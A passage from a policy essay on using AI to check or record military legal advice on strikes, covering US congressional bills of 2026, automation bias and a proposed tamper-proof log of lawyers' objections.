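Two of the Senate bills would help a little. Schiff's bill would require a new review if changes to the algorithms made a weapon system materially different from the approved version. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require certain AI contractors to report unauthorised changes to instructions, safety filters and monitoring systems within 72 hours, and Congress would be told within another 7 days. But a change that the Secretary of Defense ordered would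 be authorised, so the reporting rule would not cover it.

A change to the system may stand even when outsiders can see it. If the Office of Legal Counsel rules that a campaign is lawful, the government can openly tell the system to apply that opinion, just as it tells its human lawyers. Outside tests can prevent the government from doing this in secret, but the system would still not be independent of the government.

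### Could a clean result silence an objection?

A commander might answer a lawyer's objection to an attack by pointing out that the AI found nothing wrong. How much weight the AI's finding deserves depends on how often it misses unlawful attacks. Suppose a staff lawyer's objections are right half the time and the AI has not flagged the attack. If the AI catches 90% of unlawful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of lawful ones, the chance that the lawyer is right falls from 50% to about 10%. If it catches only 25% of unlawful attacks, the chance falls only to 44%, which is no reason to dismiss the objection.

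The commander will seldom know which of these cases applies. Human Rights Watch warns that users may not be able to tell at the time that an AI's inferences are unreliable. Automation bias makes them more likely to trust the AI when it reports no problems.

The system should therefore show flags and never issue an approval. This only partly solves the problem, because staff will soon learn that no flag means the AI found nothing. The force also needs a rule that an objection goes to a senior lawyer whether or not the AI agrees, and that nobody may cite the lack of a flag as a reason to overrule a lawyer. According to Just Security, the Senate's defence bill would train personnel to question and override AI outputs. That training would support such a rule but not replace it.

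### A keeper of the record

A more modest system would only make sure that somebody records a human lawyer's objection to the attack, which few rules now require, and that nobody deletes the record. It would give no opinion of its own on the attack.

Most of this needs only ordinary software. When the lawyer objects to Option A, the system saves the text of the objection, the time and a copy of the strike file as it stood then. If the commander goes ahead, the system prompts the commander for a reason, saves it with the commander's name and sends a copy to a senior lawyer. People can add to the record later but cannot change existing entries. If nobody consulted a lawyer, the space for legal advice in the record stays blank.

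A language model could help with objections that nobody logged by searching the headquarters' chat messages for phrases such as "legal advises against A" and asking the lawyer whether to log each one. If the model raised 53 false alarms and each took 10 seconds to dismiss, the lawyers would lose 9 minutes instead of 16 hours. The model also does not need to be right about the law, so the disagreement among experts matters much less.

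For the boat strikes, such a record could have shown investigators what Meagher objected to and what the staff judge advocate told Admiral Bradley before the second strike on 2 September 2025. But Meagher reportedly objected to a planned campaign, so the system would have to cover advice on plans and orders as well as individual strike files.

A record can also influence a decision, as Mora's threat to sign a memo probably did in 2003. A commander who has to type a reason for overruling the lawyer may reconsider, although some will always enter a stock reason such as "military necessity".

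The system would do nothing about the four unlawful attacks that the lawyer approved, because the lawyer raised no objection to record. It protects against a commander who overrules good advice, while a checking system looks for bad advice. It also cannot prevent secrecy, since a government could keep every objection and show them to no one.

Another danger of collecting so many objections in one place is that officials could search them for the lawyers who object most and transfer those lawyers elsewhere. Assaad and Dorsey point out a similar change of use in Maven, which began as a tool for analysing video and which its operators later used for targeting. The rules for the system should forbid its use in promotions and assignments, and require a log of every search so that an inspector can see who made it.

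### Bills in Congress

Several bills from 2026 would require records of military decisions that involve AI. Kelly's bill covers autonomous weapons and other AI capabilities, and would require records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" as far as practicable. Schiff's bill has almost the same list and adds the name of the responsible commander. Gillibrand's bill would require logs and retained records for AI that supports lethal targeting, including software that recommends targets. It would probably also cover AI that checks a lawyer's advice, so the Pentagon would have to keep a record of what the system flagged.

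None of these lists mentions legal advice. A staff judge advocate does not operate the weapon, so a file could meet every requirement in Kelly's or Schiff's list and still omit the lawyer's objection. Adding "legal advice and any legal objection" to the list of records would close this gap. Just Security likewise criticises the bills for giving little guidance on what investigators would need to reconstruct a decision. Kelly's bill would also let operators report concerns without fear of reprisal, but only about a system's reliability or the quality of its controls. It would not protect a lawyer who thinks that a reliable weapon is about to hit an unlawful target.

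The Senate Armed Services Committee put some of these ideas into its draft of the annual defence bill in June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to record the data and logic used to select targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure the systems work in realistic conditions, although the administration proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The less detailed House version would have the Pentagon revise its directive on autonomous weapons to cover AI that recommends or influences decisions to use force, and to require audits and traceable decisions.

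By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong safeguards, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The two chambers usually vote on a compromise text in December or January.
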